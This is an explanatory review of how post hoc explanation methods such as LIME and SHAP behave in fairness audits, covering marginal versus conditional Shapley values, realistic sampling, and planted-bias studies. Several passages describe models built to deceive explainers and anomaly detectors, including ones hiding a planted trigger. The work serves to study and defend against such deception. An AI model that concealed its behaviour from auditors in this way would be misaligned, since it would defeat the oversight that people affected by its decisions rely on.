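The 5,040 combinations share models and datasets, so they are far from independent findings. In the sentence pairs that produced the most differences, the task was to identify the gender in the sentence, an unusual task for a model under audit. Differences were less frequent when the task was to predict reoffending. The largest model had about 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it often showed fewer differences than the smaller ones. Still, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one method or measure.

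### Causes and remedies

The gaps between groups depend partly on the model. A simple surrogate fits a simple model better, which probably explains why LIME's imitations of logistic regression had smaller accuracy gaps than its imitations of neural networks. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found group differences more often with complex, non-linear models. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) studied LIME and, according to Dhaini and colleagues, examined the influence of small samples and differences in the distribution of features, as well as model complexity.

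The gaps also seem to arise partly because other features carry information about group membership. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten features in the intensive-care data that carried almost no information about a patient's sex, the accuracy gaps of the global surrogates shrank to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, decision trees still had gaps of up to 6.6 points on a measure of how well a surrogate ranks the cases. An auditor could not use this as a general remedy, because the organisation chooses the deployed model's features.

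Biased training data do not fully explain why the quality of explanations differs between genders. Dhaini and colleagues trained two language models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, and more than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. They infer that the explanation methods contribute to these differences. However, all the methods applied to a given model often produced more faithful explanations for the same gender, which suggests that the model largely determines which gender gets the better explanations.

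The consequences for decisions are less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model's predictions and their explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly about men and women. They estimate that more than 200 of the 60,000 or so people who apply to US law schools in a year could get the wrong decision for this reason. This estimate is rough, because the simulation's assumptions about human behaviour come from studies of a different task.

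Robust training, which gives extra weight to cases that a model gets wrong, narrowed the gaps but did not close them. For LIME, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted each local linear model twice, the second time giving more weight to the altered copies that the first fit had misclassified. With neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained, for example on the income data. For decision-tree surrogates, they tried a simpler remedy, sampling the smaller groups more often until all groups were the same size. This did not consistently narrow the gaps, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

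## Why does it matter which inputs an explanation method tries?

LIME and SHAP both query the model on altered copies of a case, and neither checks whether the copies resemble anyone who might apply for a loan. For tabular data, LIME makes copies by adding random noise to each feature separately, while SHAP mixes the applicant's values with values from the background data. Both procedures ignore the relationships between features, so they can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any the model receives in use.

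### Applicants who could not exist

Suppose a 25-year-old who has worked for two years applies for a loan. To estimate the model's output given only her age, SHAP keeps her age and replaces her years of work with someone else's. If that person is 55 and has worked for 30 years, the resulting input describes a 25-year-old who has worked for 30 years, which is impossible. The model still returns a score because its input is just two numbers.

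Training does not determine how a model should score an impossible applicant, because it adjusts the model to predict well on past cases, and no past case looks like this one. Two models that are equally accurate on real applicants can therefore give the impossible one very different scores. No such person will ever apply, but the score can still change the explanation of a real decision.

Take a lender with only two kinds of applicant. Half are 25 and have worked for two years, and half are 55 and have worked for 30 years. The "work rule" approves anyone who has worked for at least ten years. The "work-and-age rule" also requires the applicant to be at least 40.

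| Age | Years in work | Share of applicants | Work rule | Work-and-age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 30 | 50% | approve | approve |
| 25 | 2 | 50% | refuse | refuse |
| 55 | 2 | none | refuse | refuse |
| 25 | 30 | none (impossible) | approve | refuse |

The two rules make the same decision about every real applicant. To explain the approval of a 55-year-old, SHAP needs the average output when it knows neither feature, one of them, or both:

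| Known features | Work rule | Work-and-age rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| age | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| years in work | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the work rule, age gets 0 and years in work gets 0.5. Under the work-and-age rule, each feature gets 0.25. An auditor looking for age discrimination would clear the first model and suspect the second, although they differ only in how they treat a 25-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

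In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They then trained a model that detected the outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the first five features. With SHAP's usual way of drawing values for missing features, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the readings had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level.

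The altered copies caused the errors. Mixing features from a case whose hidden value is 0 with features from one whose hidden value is 1 breaks the pattern that marks a normal case. The model labelled many of these mixtures as outliers, so the explanations reflected outliers that the sampling had created. Errors were far rarer when Frye and colleagues drew the missing features from cases consistent with the known features. They found a related problem with images of handwritten digits. When they filled in missing pixels from other digits, the model could make sensible predictions only if most of the pixels came from the original image.

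These errors can occur without bad intent, but an organisation with something to hide can also exploit the weakness. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can fail to detect that a model decides on race alone (reported in Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*). Researchers have since defended against this mainly by making the altered copies more realistic or by checking whether the model behaves normally on them.

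### Generating realistic copies

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, replaced the usual sampling with data generators, which are models that learn the patterns in a dataset and produce new cases with similar patterns. They tried three:

- A tree generator builds many random decision trees from the real data. To create a case, it follows a path down one tree, setting feature values along the way, and draws the remaining features from the real cases at the end of the path. If the tree splits on age first, a young applicant's work history will come from young people.
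- A cluster generator, based on a simple kind of neural network, describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and draws new cases from them.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Random variation in the reconstruction yields new cases similar to the original.

They added these generators to LIME, SHAP and IME. IME is an older method that, like SHAP, estimates Shapley values, but it does so without fitting a linear model. It replaces some of a case's values with values from the data and averages the resulting changes in the prediction.

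The tests used three standard datasets. COMPAS describes 6,172 defendants in Florida, German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants, and Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and the white share of a community's population, respectively. For each dataset, the researchers built models that decided real cases on the sensitive attribute alone but were designed to hide this from explanation methods. They counted how often each method's explanations ranked that attribute first. The test was demanding because they built some of the deceptive models with the same generators that the defence used.

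The tree and cluster generators made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit. The autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen settings. SHAP improved most with the tree generator, but less than LIME did. IME was already fairly resistant with its original sampling, and the researchers recommend it for sensitive cases.

On Communities and Crime, the generators did not make LIME much more robust. That dataset has 100 features, many of them shares of the same total, such as the white and Asian shares of the population. These shares have to add up to 100%, and a generator that learns only approximate patterns will often break that rule. This is a serious limitation for audits, since financial records also contain totals, ratios and dates that have to agree.

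SHAP also combines some of the applicant's own values with values from a generated case, and the mixture may be unrealistic even when both the applicant and the generated case are realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja reduced this problem by generating cases close to the applicant. They suggest that a later version could fix the known values and then generate the others to fit, a form of conditional sampling.

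The defence requires data to train the generator, preferably the data used to train the model. The researchers therefore want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. An auditor who relies on data from the audited organisation has to trust that the organisation did not hand-pick the data. The auditor may also have to try several generators, since the wrong one can make matters worse. But the defence doesn't have to succeed every time, because even a few explanations that rank race first give the auditor a reason to investigate.

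Better sampling also changed LIME's scores considerably when nobody was attempting deception, but it hardly changed the scores from SHAP and IME. An auditor should therefore not compare LIME scores from an earlier audit with scores from the generator-based version.

Other researchers have tried different ways to produce realistic copies. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe a version of SHAP that draws background cases from the neighbourhood of the applicant, and a version of LIME that applies constraints supplied by the user, for example that years in work cannot exceed age minus 16. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that experts have to write these constraints by hand, and that the method works only with discrete data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, lists several more that sample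 from a learned model of the data.

### Checking for abnormal behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the explanation method's sampling as it is and examine how the model responds to it. Their detector needs only the model's final decisions and a sample of realistic cases that the auditor has collected. For each case, it finds the most similar cases in the sample and compares two distances: $d_{\text{same}}$, the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$, the typical distance to neighbours that got the other one. The normality score is

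$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

Suppose an applicant's approved neighbours are at distance 1 and the refused neighbours at distance 3. If the model approves the applicant, the score is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. If it refuses, the score is $1/(1+3) = 0.25$, because the applicant most resembles people the model approves. A low score alone is not evidence of wrongdoing, since every model has cases near the border between approval and refusal.

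The detector therefore compares the distribution of scores for a set of real cases with the distribution for the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes from them. It computes $\Delta$, roughly how much lower the average score is for the copies. A large $\Delta$ suggests that the model applies different standards to the altered copies. The auditor raises an alarm when $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold.

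The experiments used the same three datasets. Some of the models concealed their reliance on the sensitive attribute and others did not.

| Dataset | LIME, not concealing | LIME, concealing | SHAP, not concealing | SHAP, concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

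With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 would have caught every deceptive model without a false alarm. With LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 would have. LIME's copies are less realistic, so even non-deceptive models behave oddly on them. An auditor with a new dataset would not know in advance where such a narrow range lies, and a LIME result of 0.115 could come from either kind of model.

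An auditor can also use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding altered copies with abnormally low scores, making new ones to replace them, and fitting the explanation to the resulting set. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the repaired rankings agreed with the features that the models actually used. For one deceptive COMPAS model, LIME's agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for a model without concealment. SHAP's agreement on COMPAS improved less, from 0.24 to between 0.26 and 0.28, compared with 0.29 without concealment.

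The detector works with little data. On COMPAS it performed almost as well with a tenth of the sample. Its results became stable after about 1,000 altered copies, a small fraction of the millions that LIME or SHAP generates to explain a whole test set. The main difficulties are collecting realistic cases independently and paying for queries if the organisation charges for access to the model. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test organisations that deceive only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to catch.

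### Tests and improvements since 2025

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the original COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They then tried a much simpler defence, multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product identified race across a wider range of deceptive models than SHAP alone, and its accuracy declined more gradually than LIME's. This is a little surprising, because a score near zero from either method pulls the product towards zero. The deceptive models were built to deceive either LIME or SHAP, and the researchers acknowledge that a fair test would need a model built to deceive the combination.

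Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, report that they trained models whose explanations hid a planted feature and which the anomaly detector did not flag. The feature was an artificial trigger, not race or sex, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary discrimination can escape detection in the same way. But an auditor still has good reason not to treat a clean result as proof that a model hides nothing. A flag is more informative, provided the auditor has first measured $\Delta$ on comparable models that conceal nothing.

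Like Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends querying the model only on realistic inputs. For SHAP, the thorough way to do this is to draw the missing features from people who share the known ones, but this changes what the scores mean.

### The lender again, with realistic draws

In the first calculation for the lender who approves everyone with postcode 1, race got 0 and postcode got 0.5. That calculation drew the missing feature without regard to the known one, and the results are called marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values use a different value for each set of known features:

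$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

This is the average output among people who share the applicant's values on the features in $S$. For the approved applicant with both features at 1, the two versions compare as follows.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| race | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| postcode | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the entry for race alone has changed. Among applicants of race 1, 90% have postcode 1, so the model approves 90% of them. The Shapley formula then gives

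$$\phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.9) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.2.$$

Race now gets two-fifths of the credit for the approval, although the model ignores it. The amount depends on how closely the two features match in the population, while the model stays the same throughout:

| Share of applicants whose race and postcode match | Race | Postcode |
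|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The result is stranger for an applicant with race 1 and postcode 0, whom the model refuses. The conditional values are $-0.7$ for postcode and $+0.2$ for race. An applicant who saw these scores would probably conclude that the lender had counted race in their favour, when it had not considered race at all.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that conditional Shapley values could mislead a fairness audit. A lender might ignore a feature as required, yet the values could lead an auditor to believe that the lender's model was sensitive to it. In the paper's own test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but the other seven, including the patient's sex, still got nonzero conditional values.

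### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values are also much harder to compute. With two yes/no features, the auditor can look up everyone who shares the applicant's race. Exact matching fails when features take many values. Suppose the data include each applicant's income to the penny, age in days and exact debt, and no two applicants share any of these values. Once one feature is known, the applicant is the only match. The first feature in every ordering then gets the whole difference between this prediction and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same score, regardless of how the model uses them.

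Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect. Counting people with similar values as matches avoids it, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be, and no rule sets that threshold.

The alternative is to train another model to estimate the conditional averages. Frye and colleagues tried two approaches. One learns to generate the missing features from the known ones and can be reused for many models trained on the same data. The other, which learns to predict the audited model's output directly from incomplete cases, was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many queries, but it must be retrained for every audited model. With either approach, the auditor relies on a second model whose errors can alter the explanation of the audited model.

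Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduced the work by using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training, so it can estimate the average for each set of known features without a separate model for each set. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the others, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and ran in a fraction of the time. But exact calculation still has to cover every set of features, so they kept to small problems, such as a simulation with eight features and therefore 256 sets.

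Software has helped make marginal values the usual choice. Lundberg and Lee approximated their conditional definition with marginal averages. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, says the marginal version remains popular because it is simpler to compute and the standard SHAP software is convenient. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default. It adds that neither *shapr* nor another current package provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for its conditional importances. Without such intervals, an auditor would have trouble telling whether a small conditional score for race differs from zero.

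### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct, not just a convenient approximation. Their causal argument is about the numbers entered into a program, not the real attributes of the person they describe, so it doesn't require a theory of why race and postcode are related. On their view, replacing marginal draws with conditional ones introduces an error into SHAP rather than correcting one.

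The work-and-age rule and the work rule have the same conditional values, 0.25 for age and 0.25 for years in work, even though the work rule contains no age condition. Only their marginal values differ, so an auditor who wants to know whether the lender wrote an age limit into its program needs the marginal values.

An experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, supports the marginal version when the goal is to lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. They trained a simple model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then changed up to ten features to the population average, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking gave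 importance to features the model didn't use, because they were correlated with features it did use, and changing them didn't affect the prediction.

### The case for conditional values

Frye and colleagues reply that marginal values are a poor way to study a program because they mix its behaviour on real cases with its behaviour on inputs it was not trained on. The response to an impossible applicant may reveal the author's intention if someone wrote the rule by hand, but in a neural network it may be an accident of training. Their outlier experiment is strong evidence for this view, since the correct explanation was known and marginal values often missed it.

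They also argue that a model's formula can be misleading about how the model behaves. If race and postcode matched for every applicant, "approve when race = 1" and "approve when postcode = 1" would refuse the same people, who would be equally badly off under either rule. Marginal values would give all the credit to race under the first rule and none under the second, whereas conditional values would be 0.25 for each feature under both. Frye and colleagues showed on census data that a model can have a marginal value of zero for sex and still make almost the same predictions as a model that relies on sex. The conditional values were similar for both models.

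For highly accurate models, conditional values indicate how much each feature helps to predict the true outcome. To check this, Frye and colleagues used survey data on ten drugs to predict whether people had taken an eleventh, LSD. They trained a separate model on every possible set of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten. In other tests, some features had negative marginal values when averaged over the whole dataset, which would suggest that those features made the model less accurate. The values were negative because marginal draws put too much weight on rare or unrealistic combinations of features.

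### Which question does each version answer?

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about relationships in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more sceptical, arguing that Shapley values are unsuited to measuring importance except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

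For a fairness audit, the distinction that Chen and colleagues draw is the useful one. Marginal values address the question "Does the program respond to the race it is given?" Conditional values address a different question, "How much does an applicant's race tell us about the decision?" The two possible rules for the original lender, where race and postcode match for 90% of applicants, give these scores for the applicant with both features at 1:

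| Rule | Marginal: race | Marginal: postcode | Conditional: race | Conditional: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve when postcode = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Approve when race = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The marginal scores clearly distinguish the rules. The auditor can tell from them that deleting race from the inputs would change nothing under the first rule, but not that this rule approves 90% of one race and 10% of the other. The conditional scores reflect the link between race and the decision, but they barely differ between a lender that uses only race and one that never uses it. Someone who reads 0.2 as proof that the model used race would falsely accuse the first lender.

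An audit report that gives SHAP values should therefore state which version it used. The name of a software option does not always make this clear. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's path-following setting, which an auditor might take for a conditional method, gave results much closer to the marginal values.

An auditor interested in a single protected attribute can answer both questions with simpler tests. In the lending example, the conditional value for "race alone", 0.9, is the approval rate of race 1, which the auditor can get by counting decisions, without the Shapley formula or a generator. To find out whether the program responds to race, the auditor can change race in the input and query the model again.

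The altered applicants in such a test still have to be realistic. In the lending data, changing the race of an applicant whose race and postcode are both 1 gives race 0 and postcode 1. This combination describes 5% of real applicants, so the result applies to people the lender actually encounters. With dozens of features, the auditor can look for real applicants similar to each altered one and exclude any altered applicants that have no close match.

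## Can explanations find a bias that nobody suspected?

Changing a feature and running the model again tests only the suspicions an auditor already has. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody would have thought to test. An explanation scores every feature, so it might reveal a bias that nobody suspected.

Confirming a suspected bias is much easier than discovering an unknown one. An auditor who suspects a feature can pick cases that contain it and check whether the explanations attribute the predictions to it. To discover an unknown bias, the auditor must happen to examine cases that contain the feature, the explanations must attribute the predictions to it, and the auditor must recognise it as a problem without knowing what to look for. "Posting" was easy to recognise because it plainly has nothing to do with religion. But a model for diagnosing lung disease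 might respond to the brightness of the X-ray, which differs between hospitals. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image with the highest attributions, might then highlight the lungs, and a doctor would see nothing wrong.

### Planting a bias

Nobody can count the unknown biases that real audits have missed. Researchers therefore plant a bias themselves and check whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this in four steps:

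1. Choose an artefact that has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and add it to the training images of one class.
2. Train a model on the altered images.
3. Verify that the model relies on the artefact.
4. Explain the model's predictions, and compare the explanations with those for a sound model.

For step 3 they defined a spurious score. If $j$ is the class that had the artefact in training, the score is

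$$P\bigl(\text{prediction on } x \text{ with the artefact added} = j \;\bigm|\; \text{prediction on } x \neq j\bigr).$$

Suppose the model puts 1,000 untagged hand X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty", and pasting on the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty". The score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on an artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

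Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. Two of the artefacts, the tag and a pattern of stripes, were easy to see. The third, a slight blur of the background, they classed as non-visible. They tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution, in the form of heat maps from four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back to the pixels).
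- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The method finds the direction in the network's internal responses that separates these examples from other images, and measures how the class score changes in that direction.
- Training point ranking, which estimates how much each training image influenced the model's error on a given image and lists the most influential ones.

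### What the heat maps revealed

To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity. On their reading, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons, with these results for the bone-age models:

| Comparison | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
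|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artefact: flawed model's map against an ideal map that marks only the artefact | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown artefact: flawed against sound model, on images without the artefact | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: flawed against sound model, on images with the artefact | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A good method would score high in the top row and low in the other two. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored close to the plain gradient. When the auditor knew to look at images with the artefact, the heat maps revealed the tag but not the blur.

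The middle row represents an auditor who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert this auditor. Guided backpropagation clearly supports this conclusion, because its maps for the two models look alike. The plain gradient's maps did differ, with a weak similarity of 0.37. But a real auditor has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, and a map that differs from the sound model's need not look defective.

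False alarms are just as troubling, because an auditor who sees a tag highlighted in an image could wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to models that did not rely on the tag, the heat maps still resembled the ideal map for a model that does. The similarity was between 0.46 and 0.61 for bone age and between 0.73 and 0.81 for dog breeds.

### Concepts, training images and users

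Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. The user has to supply the concepts, so the method can only test for biases the user has already thought of. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a variant that uses image segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in a quarter of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

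Training point ranking did respond to all three artefacts, including the blur. When a flawed model was given an image with the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images also had it. But the auditor has to start from such an image and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common check on these rankings is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image being explained. The flawed models did better on this check, so it could give an auditor false confidence in them.

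Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some participants that the model might rely on an artefact. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
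|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who knew about possible artefacts and saw concept activation rejected the flawed model. Participants who had not been told about artefacts but saw heat maps or concept activation gave it a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound model. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, a hospital would be unlikely to withdraw a model on that basis.

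### What later work found

These results come from two convolutional networks, a type of image classifier that was already several years old in 2022. Later work has confirmed some of the results and qualified others.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied most directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-artefact comparison, against 1.000 for ideal heat maps. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on images of simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

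The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, 80% to 89% with training point rankings and 71% to 74% with concept-based explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps, it was right 84% to 90% of the time on images from the affected class that did not contain the artefact. So the explanations contained information about the bias, though often in a form that people could not see. An auditor can't easily use this information, because the classifier learned from 140 models with known labels and one particular artefact, and no such collection exists for a bias that nobody suspects.

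Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a classifier of everyday images. One made the network label photos containing a fork as cicadas. They gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. They point out that no method that relies on a dataset can reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an example in which the training images of sheep had a red square but the test images did not. When the model misclassified a test image, the heat map highlighted the animal, because there was no square to highlight. Only tracing the error back to the training images could expose the cause.

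Feature synthesis avoids this problem by generating images from scratch that push the model towards a chosen answer. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), crowdworkers in the 2023 benchmark picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, and a competition entry later beat that record. Guessing would give 12.5%. But a real auditor has no list of options that is sure to include the right one.

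More recent methods look for patterns across many explanations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which clusters many heat maps so that an unusual strategy forms its own cluster. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the parts of sound recordings that explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe them, and had a language model list the recurring themes. In controlled tests, this reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. A person still has to read the list, but "laughter" is much easier to recognise as a problem than a coloured patch on one spectrogram.

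The themes in such a list are only possible biases and still need to be tested. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first screens each suspected feature on examples where it points to the wrong answer. For instance, if a word occurs mostly in positive reviews, the method checks the negative reviews that contain it. A model that relies on the word will label these positive more often than negative reviews without it. The method then tests the features that pass this screen using altered texts. It seems right to use explanations to find possible biases and direct tests to confirm them.

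### Race in X-rays

Medical images contain a signal of patients' race that nobody planted and that experts cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random member of a racial group a higher score for that group than it gives a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still worked on images from other hospitals.

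The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for black patients at about 0.95. Networks also predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

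Gichoya and colleagues call heat maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently accounted for the predictions of race. When they covered the regions that the heat maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. A heat map shows where a signal is but not what about those pixels matters, so it is of little use when the signal is almost everywhere.

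Methods that describe the difference have suggested how models predict race, but their suggestions conflict. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to show what changed a model's prediction of race. Ribs and other bones became more conspicuous, which the researchers interpret as bone mineral density. This is hard to reconcile with the clipping experiment, although Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone information may have survived it. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, instead attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, such as how the images were taken. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race much less accurately, apparently by relying on known differences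 between the patient groups. The cause may well vary with the type of scan and the dataset.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the study shows that the information is available, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. They say they did not establish any new disparity. Earlier research had found a disparity by counting errors. Models reading chest X-rays wrongly classified black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. An auditor can count these errors without knowing how the model recognises race, provided the dataset records patients' race.

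### Hate speech: finding biased predictions, choosing fair models

Explanations are better at detecting bias when the auditor knows which features to watch. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. They tested 16 variants of feature attribution on two datasets and five language models, from BERT (a small model from 2018) to Qwen3-8B. The comments mentioned a race, a gender or a religion, and the researchers had lists of the words that identify each group.

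They measured the bias of a single prediction by swapping the group. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for comment $x$, let $g$ be the group that the comment mentions, and let $x^{(g')}$ be the same comment about group $g'$. With $G$ the set of groups, individual unfairness is

$$IU(x) = \Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|.$$

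If a model rates a comment about black people as toxic with 80% probability, and the same comment about white people with 65%, the unfairness is 15 points. For the explanation, they took the largest score, ignoring its sign, of any identity word in the comment. They then computed the correlation between this score and the unfairness across many comments. These are some of the results for race:

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
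|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete the word and record the change), sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The choice of method matters a great deal because a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, each with its own gradient, and methods combine these gradients differently. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel out, which taking their overall length avoids. Even a modest correlation of 0.32 can still sort predictions usefully. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient scores, the average unfairness was 5.02 points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest.

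Scores on deletion tests of faithfulness did not predict which methods would detect bias. For BERT, the method that did best on those tests had a correlation of 0.40 with unfairness, while attention did much worse on the tests but had a correlation of 0.62. The deletion tests cover every word in a comment, while the bias measure concerns only identity words. In a study with six annotators, the explanations they found easiest to read were among the least helpful for judging bias.

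The researchers next used explanations in training. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}},$$

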